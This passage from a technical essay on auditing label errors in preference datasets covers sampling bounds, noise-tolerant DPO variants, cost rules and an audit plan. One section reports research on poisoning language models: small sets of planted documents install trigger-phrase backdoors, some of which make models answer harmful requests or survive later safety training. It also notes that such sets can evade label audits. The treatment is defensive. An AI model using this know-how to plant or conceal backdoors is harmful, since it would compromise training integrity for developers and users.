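Here g_i is the gradient of the loss on label i, the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. g_trusted is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive result means that giving label i more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set, so the label is suspect. For a language model, H is far too large to invert. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) approximates the inverse and compresses each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

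One study tested influence scores on 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of the HH dataset. It flipped 6.6% of the labels in one version to favour longer answers, and 4.2% in another to favour flattering ones. For the length test, the trusted set held 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was concise. For the flattery test, it held 171 pairs in which the better answer was free of flattery. Influence scores found the flipped labels better than GPT-4o and several outlier detectors did. People also reviewed 100 of the original HH labels that the method flagged, and judged 47 to be wrong.

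The method can find only errors that the trusted set exposes, so Min and colleagues built a different set for each bias. A record that trains a model to misbehave after a secret phrase would probably have little influence on trusted labels that never contain the phrase. There is also little evidence so far on how well the method works on other data. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) found it promising for filtering noisy preference labels, but tested it on only one small dataset because of the compute required. A version that compares gradients directly, which takes less compute, was better at finding helpful examples and possibly worse at finding harmful ones.

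### Measuring what a method catches and misses

A flagging method's precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and its recall is the share of wrong labels that it flags. Precision is easy to measure by checking the flagged labels or a random sample of them, but the result for one dataset can't be assumed to hold for another. When Northcutt and colleagues ran the same method on ten test sets, reviewers confirmed that 15% of the flagged labels in MNIST (handwritten digits) and 90% of those in AudioSet (sound clips) were wrong.

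Recall is harder, because it depends on errors that nobody has found. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, got round this by creating the errors themselves. They replaced accepted labels with wrong ones that real annotators had given to the same items, then ranked the labels by the average prediction of three language models. The table shows the share of errors they found by reviewing the top of the ranking:

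| Data | Wrong labels | Found when reviewing as many labels as there are errors | Found when reviewing twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| TweetNLP (parts of speech), errors by individual annotators | 5% | 66% | 88% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs), errors by individual annotators | 5% | 46% | 68% |
| TweetNLP, errors shared by most crowdworkers | 20% | 48% | 65% |

Random lists of the lengths in the third column would find 5% of the errors in the first two rows and 20% in the last. The ranking therefore found about 13 times as many of the individual annotators' errors in TweetNLP as chance would, but only 2.3 times as many of the shared ones. The models had learned the shared errors from their training labels. They could learn a planted pattern in the same way, and the remaining planted records would then look normal.

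Labels swapped at random were much easier to find than human errors. Random swaps produced distinctly high losses, while the losses on human errors overlapped with those on correct labels. Recall measured on random swaps is therefore likely to be higher than recall on human errors. Chong and colleagues point out that measuring recall exactly on a dataset with human errors would mean rechecking every label, and suggest estimating the total number of errors from a sample.

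### Why a flagged list gives no error rate

The number of labels flagged depends heavily on the method. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, ran confident learning (described in the previous section) and dataset cartography on three Russian text datasets. Dataset cartography flags labels to which a model gives a low probability throughout training. On TERRa, a set of 2,337 sentence pairs, confident learning flagged 35% of the labels and cartography flagged 11%. On a much larger set of forum messages, confident learning flagged 4% and cartography flagged 9%.

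The paper takes the 35% as a sign of very noisy annotation, but a weak model is at least as likely an explanation. Trained on all the TERRa labels, the model scored only 0.64 out of 1 on test data for a question with two possible answers, so it would have disagreed with roughly a third of the labels even if every one had been correct. The list still had some value on TERRa, where removing the flagged labels raised the score to 0.66, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 0.52. On the other two datasets, removing flagged labels made the model slightly worse.

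Checking every flagged label by hand gives a minimum number of errors but no maximum. In ImageNet, the errors that crowdworkers confirmed among flagged labels amounted to 6% of all the images, less than a third of the 19% implied by the expert checks described earlier. The auditor also cannot apply the error rate among flagged labels to the rest, because the method selects labels that look wrong. In HH, for example, Song and colleagues' judge faulted 32% of flagged pairs and 15% of randomly chosen ones.

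*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* proves that no analysis of the flagged labels alone can show how many unflagged labels are wrong. Two datasets could have identical flagged labels and identical verdicts on them, while the unflagged labels are all correct in one and all wrong in the other. An auditor who checks only flagged labels sees the same results in both cases, so any valid upper bound must allow for every unflagged label being wrong. The paper deals with searches for relevant documents, as in legal discovery, but the same argument applies with unflagged wrong labels in place of missed relevant documents.

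### Reviewing the flagged labels and sampling the rest

Suppose a method flags 50,000 of 1,000,000 labels. Experts review all 50,000 and correct the 4,000 that are wrong. A checker then examines 3,000 labels drawn at random from the other 950,000 and finds no errors. The hypergeometric formula gives 95% confidence that at most 946 errors remain, about 0.1% of the unflagged labels. The method's recall is then at least 4,000/(4,000 + 946), or 81%. If the experts had found only 200 errors, the bound on remaining errors would still be 946, but the lower bound on recall would fall to 17%.

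Without any flagging, 3,000 clean checks of the whole set would have given a bound of just under 1,000 errors, so reviewing the flagged labels hardly tightens the bound. The review does remove errors efficiently, at about 12 checks per error, and gives the sample a realistic chance of being clean. Before the review, the set contained at least 4,000 errors, so a random sample of 3,000 labels would have included about 12 of them. If 300 errors remain afterwards, the sample has a 39% chance of containing none. One error in the sample would raise the bound to about 1,500, and two to about 2,000.

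Pushing the bound below 250 takes about 11,300 clean checks. The same paper shows how little room there is for improvement. Suppose an audit examines T of the N₀ unflagged labels, and someone has hidden m errors among them at random. The chance that the audit misses all of them is at least 1 − mT/N₀. When it does, it sees exactly what it would see in a clean set and reaches the same conclusion. If the audit may wrongly pass a bad set with probability δ and wrongly fail a clean one with probability β, the average number of checks on a clean set must be at least

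(1 − β − δ) × N₀/m

With both probabilities at 5%, m = 250 and N₀ = 950,000, the minimum is 3,420 checks. This applies to every valid audit, including those that use each result to choose the next label. A better design might cut the 11,300 checks by up to two-thirds, but not to a few hundred.

These bounds are valid only if checkers recognise every wrong label. If they catch only half, the bound rises from 946 to about 1,900. The detection rate measured on ordinary mistakes may be much too high for errors designed to look correct.

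### Fixing the method before the sample is seen

The auditor must fix the flagging method before anyone sees the verdicts on the audit sample. Suppose the auditor finds two errors in the 3,000 checks, then lowers the flagging threshold until both fall inside the flagged list. The remaining sampled labels now contain no errors, but only because the auditor chose the threshold to capture the two already found. Errors outside the sample are still there, and the bound for an error-free sample no longer holds.

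After a failed audit, auditors can study the errors it found, improve the method and flag more labels, but they then need a fresh random sample to certify the result. They can't reuse the old sample even if they know only that the audit failed, because that fact alone gives them some information about where the errors are.

An auditor who is unsure how many labels to flag can specify several lists in advance, each containing the one before, along with a target for missed errors. For example, the lists might cover 2%, 5% and 10% of the labels, with a target of at most 1,000 missed errors. The auditor tests the lists from longest to shortest, stops at the first failure, and uses the shortest list that passed. Each test can use the full 5% risk of a false conclusion. Shorter lists can't miss fewer errors than longer ones, so a false conclusion can occur only if the first list in the sequence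 that doesn't actually meet the target wrongly passes its test. The procedure gives a pass or fail against the target, not a separate bound for each list.

### Small numbers of planted records

An attacker may need only a few hundred records, however large the dataset is. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, this hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, took hold at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not take hold with 100 documents. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

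In fine-tuning, the later training stage that uses alignment data, the number of planted records also mattered more than their share. The backdoor made a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on its success. Limiting the error rate may therefore not rule out a backdoor, because a 1% limit on 100,000 labels permits 1,000 wrong ones, all of which could be planted.

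Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic later training. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Their fine-tuning examples also weren't preference labels. Earlier researchers had planted backdoors through preference data but usually reported the share of poisoned records rather than the number, so the number needed for preference labels is less clear.

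A later paper, *SilentCall* (2026), suggests that 250 isn't a universal threshold. In 161 fine-tuning experiments on one small model, the number of planted examples again mattered and their share did not, but the backdoor needed more than 250. A higher threshold helps the auditor because a random sample is more likely to include a planted record. If an attack takes 1,000 records in a million, a random sample of 3,000 will include at least one of them 95% of the time.

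Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more complex harmful behaviour, planted in the earliest training data, would survive clean training afterwards. The behaviour survived, and more strongly in larger models. In the main experiments, the planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, about 240 times as much text as in the 250 documents. The later training included DPO on HH's safety preferences, which left the backdoor almost unchanged, and the models performed normally on ordinary tests. An audit of those preference labels could not have found the problem, because the planted text was in a different dataset.

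### What a label audit certifies

After the audit in the worked example, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that at most 946 of the unreviewed labels break the written rule, assuming that the checkers can recognise a breach. That limit is almost four times the size of a set of 250 planted records, so the audit cannot rule out a set that size. Even if perfect checkers reviewed every label, they would establish only that each label is correct under the rule, and a correctly labelled record can still be harmful. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass item-by-item screening and still make a model misaligned.

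A developer who needs protection against sabotage therefore has to look beyond the labels. Souly and colleagues suggest filtering data before training and testing the trained model for backdoors. They also note that outside contractors often gather fine-tuning data and that an attacker could infiltrate them, which is a reason to record who supplied each label. Developers can also monitor the finished model. The detector in *SilentCall*, which inspects an AI agent's calls to outside tools, caught every attack in a test of about 10,000 cases and raised false alarms on 1.7% of the harmless ones. That test covered only one kind of backdoor, so it provides little evidence about attacks that work in other ways.

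## How strict should the limit be, and what does a full audit cost?

Random errors in a few percent of preference labels do little measurable harm to the trained model, so they rarely justify a strict limit by themselves. Errors that follow a pattern, or that fall on dangerous content, can do far more damage at the same rate. A developer therefore needs a moderate limit for the whole dataset and a tighter one for the labels whose errors matter most. At the prices assumed below, auditing a dataset of 200,000 labels against both limits costs about $79,000, roughly a sixth of the cost of checking every label.

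### Random errors

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH and trained two small reward models on the results, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at about 16% swapped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

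The Bradley-Terry formula explains the difference. If p is the true probability that people prefer answer A, and a share ε of the labels are flipped at random, the share of labels that favour A is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

As long as ε is below one half, the better answer still gets more than half of the labels, so a model with enough data ranks the pair correctly. But flipped labels make the preference look weaker. A score difference of 2, which means an 88% chance that the better answer is preferred, shrinks to 1.4 when 10% of labels are flipped and to 0.6 when 30% are. Developers who track only the reward model's accuracy will miss most of this loss.

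Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how label errors affect a finished language model. They flipped up to 30% of 19,852 labels from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by AI, and used DPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A reward model then compared its answers with those of a model trained on the unflipped labels. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%, where 50% would mean the two models were equally good. If the loss is roughly proportional at low rates, an extra 1% of errors would lower the win rate by about 0.4 points, less than the variation of about one point between training runs. The small gains that Song and colleagues got from repairing HH are consistent with an effect this small.

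Earlier work had suggested that reward models tolerate random label flips. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets, and their reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing is right half the time. On a dataset where the best accuracy is 65%, a model that guessed would keep 77% of it. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that performance falls faster as noise increases. Ten more points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%.

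All these experiments added flipped labels to whatever errors the original labels contained. The results therefore show how much the added errors hurt performance, and nobody knows how well the same models would have done with perfect labels.

### Errors with a pattern

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, flipped labels by a rule. A randomly generated formula scored each pair on features such as the length of its answers, and they flipped the pairs with the highest scores. They trained Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a version of HH whose preferred and rejected answers are much easier to tell apart. Their win rates compare the model after DPO with the same model before it, so a figure below 50% means that training made the answers worse:

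| Data | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 67.0% | 60.1% | 56.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| HH_Golden | 87.0% | 34.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 26.9% |

On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels turned a large improvement into a clear deterioration. The UltraFeedback results are harder to interpret because the win rate rose by eight points when the flips increased from 20% to 30%. With 1,000 test prompts, chance in the evaluation can't easily explain that rise, so the training runs may have varied a great deal. The study also has no matching run with random flips, which would show how much of the damage came from the pattern of the flips.

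Wu compared kinds of error on the same data. Swapping a random 30% of the labels changed the smaller reward model's ranking of about 20% of the test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the largest score gaps changed 23%, and swapping the 30% with the smallest gaps changed 40%, almost as many as random labels would. The last result is surprising because a wrong label on a pair with a large gap contradicts more of what the model learns elsewhere. By contrast, the 2024 study of preference noise found that three types of noise did similar harm at the same rate. The evidence that the pattern of errors matters is therefore fairly strong for some datasets, but auditors can't yet use it to determine which pattern does the most harm.

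A software fault can create systematic errors on a much larger scale than careless annotators would. Wu reports that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months, and that correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Any of the acceptance plans described earlier would have rejected such a dataset within a few dozen checks. Asking annotators to review their own records might not have helped. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between chatbot answers and then had to justify their choices. In 200 cases the screen showed the answer they had rejected as their choice, and they noticed only 9% of these swaps.

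Researchers also disagree about how much wrong stored answers harm reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program compares the model's answer with a stored one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct stored answers with the model's own most frequent mistake and found training fairly robust, although this varied between models and subjects. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues the opposite and stresses that real annotation errors are systematic and ambiguous.

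### Errors in severe cases

A small number of harmful training examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the effect depends greatly on which examples are used. Training on one selection of 5% of the harmful data produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while another selection of the same size produced them 20% of the time.

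Ordinary tests may also fail to detect the damage. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on sets of recipes in which 10%, 20% or 30% were harmful fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The models gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions. They did give misaligned answers when the questions contained cues related to the harmful recipes, and did so more often as the harmful share grew.

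The models in these experiments learned to imitate harmful texts, so the results apply most directly to a developer who trains on answers wrongly labelled "safe". They don't show how many reversed preference labels would have the same effect, but they strengthen the case for a separate limit on severe errors.

### The labels that RLTHF flipped

One published experiment seems to show that a quarter of HH's labels are wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) describe a method that combines AI labels with a small amount of human labelling. To prepare their data, they trained a reward model on the original human labels and flipped every label that differed from its prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. They used the resulting labels as the correct answers in all the main experiments.

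As evidence that flipping the labels helped, the researchers trained one model with DPO on each version of the data and compared it with the model before DPO. On HH, the win rate rose from 51.0% with the original labels to 55.7% with the flipped ones. On TL;DR, it rose from 59.4% to 60.2%. With 4,000 test prompts, chance in the evaluation could explain the gain on TL;DR but not the one on HH. The researchers conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. An earlier paper, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), reported a similar result from flipping the labels that disagreed most with reward models' scores.

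A reward model chose which 25% of the labels to flip, and no person confirmed that they were wrong, so the 25% is not an error rate. A model trained on the flipped data could also improve just because the labels became more consistent. Song and colleagues' AI judge rated 14.9% of the labels in a random sample of HH as wrong. If that figure were right, at least two-fifths of the flipped labels would have been correct before the change.

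The same objection applies to the paper's main claim, that 6% to 7% of the human labelling effort gives results as good as full human labelling. The "human" labels in that comparison were the flipped ones, so a reward model had already shaped them. The paper does support a narrower claim about which AI labels to correct. With the same number of human labels on HH, correcting the AI labels that a reward model doubted gave a win rate of 58.1%, compared with 52.5% for correcting randomly chosen ones.

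### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Developers can also change the training loss so that wrong labels do less harm. In plain DPO, a label pushes the model with a force of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that label. Two common variants assume that a known share ε of all labels are wrong:

conservative DPO (cDPO): 1 − p − ε

robust DPO (rDPO): 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε)

Xu, Ye and colleagues instead estimate a separate ε for each pair from features such as answer length, and call their version FA-DPO. Its force is

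(1 − 2ε) p (1 − p) / [(1 − 2ε) p + ε]

Suppose that answer A is always better, the model already gives it 88%, and a random 10% of such pairs carry the wrong label:

| Loss, with ε = 10% | Push from a correct label | Push from a wrong label | Average push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.02 | 0.78 | −0.06 |
| rDPO | 0.24 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| FA-DPO | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

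On average, rDPO gives exactly what plain DPO would give with perfect labels. cDPO pushes the model's preferences towards 50/50, because it further weakens a preference that flipped labels have already weakened.

Luo and colleagues' results agree with this arithmetic. With 30% flips, the win rate was 34.5% for DPO, 29.9% for cDPO and 40.0% for rDPO, even though both variants received the true flip rate. Two newer methods did much better. PLC-DPO, which mixes each label with its reverse according to how far the model disagrees with it, stayed at about 54% for every flip rate. So did the researchers' own method, RW-DPO, at 53% to 55%. It gives each label a weight w between 0 and 1 and assumes that

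P(recorded label) = 1/2 + (w − 1/2)m

where m runs from −1, if the model firmly contradicts the label, to 1, if it firmly agrees. A weight of 1 means full trust, 1/2 means that the label carries no information, and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1.

Both methods also beat plain DPO by about three to four points when no labels were flipped, so part of their advantage must come from something other than correcting flipped labels, unless UltraFeedback's own labels contain many errors. They also don't identify the wrong labels reliably. RW-DPO lowered the weight of only 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance would predict.

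Luo and colleagues prove that no loss can do much better on close pairs. If an auditor knows the true score difference d, has one label, and assumes a 50% chance that it was flipped, the best guess about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 12% for d = 2 and 38% for d = 0.5. A human check adds information that the data don't contain.

Patterned and deliberate errors are another weakness. FA-DPO kept a win rate of 79% to 89% on HH_Golden with up to 40% of labels flipped, but the flips followed the kind of formula the method is built to learn. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that corrections based on estimated noise rates can be brittle. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), earlier defences for training on a fixed dataset dealt with random noise or shifts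 in the data. The paper proposes versions of DPO to defend against an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels.

Tolerant losses and audits work best together. rDPO needs an error rate, which an audit can supply, and a tolerant loss reduces the harm from random errors the audit misses. But if annotators all misread the policy in the same way, the model learns their misreading, and the loss gives the wrong labels full weight because they match the model's predictions.

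### When a check is worth its price

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a simple rule for deciding how much to inspect. Let k₁ be the cost of checking one label and k₂ the cost of an error that gets through. Leaving a label unchecked costs p × k₂ on average, where p is the error rate. Checking is therefore worthwhile if

p > k₁/k₂

If checking a label costs $2 and an uncaught error costs $50, a full audit saves money only when more than 4% of the labels are wrong. For 200,000 labels, checking everything costs $400,000. Checking nothing costs $100,000 if 1% of the labels are wrong and $800,000 if 8% are. If checkers miss a fifth of the errors, the break-even error rate rises from 4% to 5%, because each check then prevents less damage.

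The rule is called all-or-none because it never calls for sampling. If the error rate is known and the same everywhere, a sample can't change the decision. Sampling is worthwhile when the rate differs between batches and nobody knows which batches are bad.

Suppose the 200,000 labels arrive in 40 batches of 5,000, and 36 batches have 1% errors while four have 10%. If the developer checks nothing, the errors cost $190,000. With the sequential test described earlier, which distinguishes a 1% error rate from 3%, sampling costs about $16,500. Checking the rejected batches in full costs about $52,000, including one or two good batches that fail by chance, and the errors left in the accepted batches cost about $87,000. The total is roughly $155,000, less than the cost of checking nothing or checking everything. If every batch instead had 1.9% errors, close to the same overall average, the test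 would reject about half of them. Checking those batches in full would cost $2 a label to prevent errors that cost $0.95 a label, so checking nothing would be cheaper.

Groups of labels within a batch can also fall on different sides of the break-even rate. If 15% of the labels an AI judge rejects are wrong, but only 0.1% of those it passes are, following the rule means checking every rejected label and only a sample of the passed ones.

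Estimating k₂ is the hard part. The training experiments suggest a low value for an isolated error in an ordinary preference label and a much higher one for an unsafe answer marked "safe". They also suggest that damage grows faster than the rule assumes by adding errors up, both when error rates are high and when errors share a pattern. The rule is therefore better for comparing groups of labels than for calculating a precise limit.

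### A plan for 200,000 labels

The following plan combines the methods for 40 batches of 5,000 labels. It assumes prices of $2 for an ordinary check, $10 for a specialist's check or an expert ruling, and one cent for an AI verdict. The ordinary checkers catch nearly all errors but also reject 3% of good labels, so an expert rules on every label they reject. Severe-harm labels make up 2% of the set, and 1% of all labels are wrong.

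1. **Gate.** Each batch goes through the sequential test for 1% against 3%. Wald's formula gives an average of 216 checks for a good batch, or 8,640 in all, and the exact average of about 225 gives 9,000. These limits are stricter than the 4% break-even rate because rejected batches go back to the contractor, which costs the developer little. A batch with 4% errors would pass only about 2% of the time.
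2. **Severe harm.** After a batch passes, specialists check a random 15% of its severe-harm labels, which makes 600 of 4,000 over the whole project. If a severe error costs $1,000, the break-even rate for these $10 checks is 1%. Up to two errors in 600 keep the upper bound just below that. With more, the specialists check the remaining 3,400 for another $34,000.
3. **AI judge.** The judge reads every accepted label. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it rejects about 11,700, of which 1,800 are wrong. People review all of these and correct the errors.
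4. **Final check.** The auditor draws 1,000 labels at random from the 188,300 that the judge passed. Two people check each one without seeing the submitted label, and an expert rules on every label that either of them rejects.

| Step | Human work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 9,000 checks, 360 expert rulings | $21,600 |
| Severe harm | 600 specialist checks | $6,000 |
| AI judge | None | $2,000 |
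| Review of rejected labels | 11,700 checks, 2,100 expert rulings | $44,400 |
| Final check | 2,000 checks, 60 expert rulings | $4,600 |
| Total | | $78,600 |

Checking every label by the same procedure would cost about $480,000. The table leaves out the cost of writing the rules, training the checkers and auditing resubmitted batches. There should be one or two of these batches if all the contractor's work is good.

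When every batch is good, the audit barely pays for itself. If each error costs $50, doing nothing would cost $100,000, while the plan costs $78,600 and leaves about 200 errors that cost another $10,000. The gate is insurance against bad batches, and stopping a single batch with 9% errors recovers its cost. A developer with a trusted contractor could save most of that cost by relaxing the gate, as the industrial standards allow.

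Suppose the final check finds one error and the severe-harm check finds none. If the developer divides the permitted 5% risk between the two claims, it can state with 95% confidence that at most 0.52% of all the labels and at most 0.55% of the severe-harm labels break the written rule. The developer should also state which version of the rule it used and who supplied the reference labels. These limits assume that the experts were right and that the checkers recognised nearly every error they saw.

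The gate's own results can't support this claim, or show that every batch has an error rate below 3%, because a batch was more likely to pass if its sample happened to have a lower error rate than the whole batch.

The final check also protects against a judge that repeats the mistakes in the labels. If the judge's true sensitivity were 30%, about 1,400 errors would remain among the labels it passed. The sample would contain about seven of those errors, giving an upper bound of 1.3% on the error rate of the passed labels. A developer with a 1% limit would then know the repair had failed.

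### What developers disclose

Shen and colleagues observed in 2024 that technical reports on leading models stressed the quality of their preference data but gave little or no detail about it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the company Skywork AI, is one of the fuller accounts since then. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million to train a family of reward models.

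In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, people labelled a "gold" set under a written protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run to see whether it worked. They could consult language models but had to make the final judgment themselves. Language models guided by the gold examples labelled a larger "silver" set for training. Over eight rounds, the reward model's mistakes on the gold set determined which kinds of pairs to label next.

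The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. A reward model kept the pairs where its confident prediction matched the existing label, and language models helped filter the rest. The finished reward models led seven public benchmarks, which is good evidence that the data were useful but doesn't bound the label error rate. A wrong label that matched the reward model's bias would easily pass the filter. Having people check a few hundred randomly chosen labels could have bounded the error rate at very little cost.

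Liu, Zeng and colleagues also offer some evidence for spending on data before changing the loss. Among reward models built on one 27-billion-parameter base model, variants with altered losses did worse on average than the original. They caution that this may not apply to other models, and the altered losses were not specifically designed to handle wrong labels.

Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, report that the Russian company SaluteDevices filtered one dataset by having three people label each pair and keeping only the pairs on which all three agreed, about 11,000. If each person erred independently on 10% of pairs, only 0.14% of the unanimous labels would be wrong, but the filter would still keep any mistakes all three shared and would remove most close calls. They also had people re-examine labels that their reward model contradicted. Many were wrong,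 but they don't say how many.

The RLTHF method, developed at Microsoft, includes a human check of fewer than 0.1% of the labels, taken from those that are easiest for the reward model. This check can reveal that an AI labeller has completely misunderstood the task, but it can't give an error rate for the dataset, because the errors are concentrated among the labels it leaves out.

### Duties in law

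Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. It lists labelling and cleaning among the practices that providers must manage. It doesn't prescribe a sample size, a confidence level or a maximum error rate, so providers have to decide what "as far as possible" means and defend the choice. They could do so with a cost calculation and a documented upper bound on the error rate.

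Article 10 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring, so it doesn't automatically apply to the preference labels behind a general chatbot. Providers of general-purpose models must separately document their training data, including where it came from and how they curated it. This could lead a developer to record its label checks, but it doesn't require the labels to meet a particular standard.
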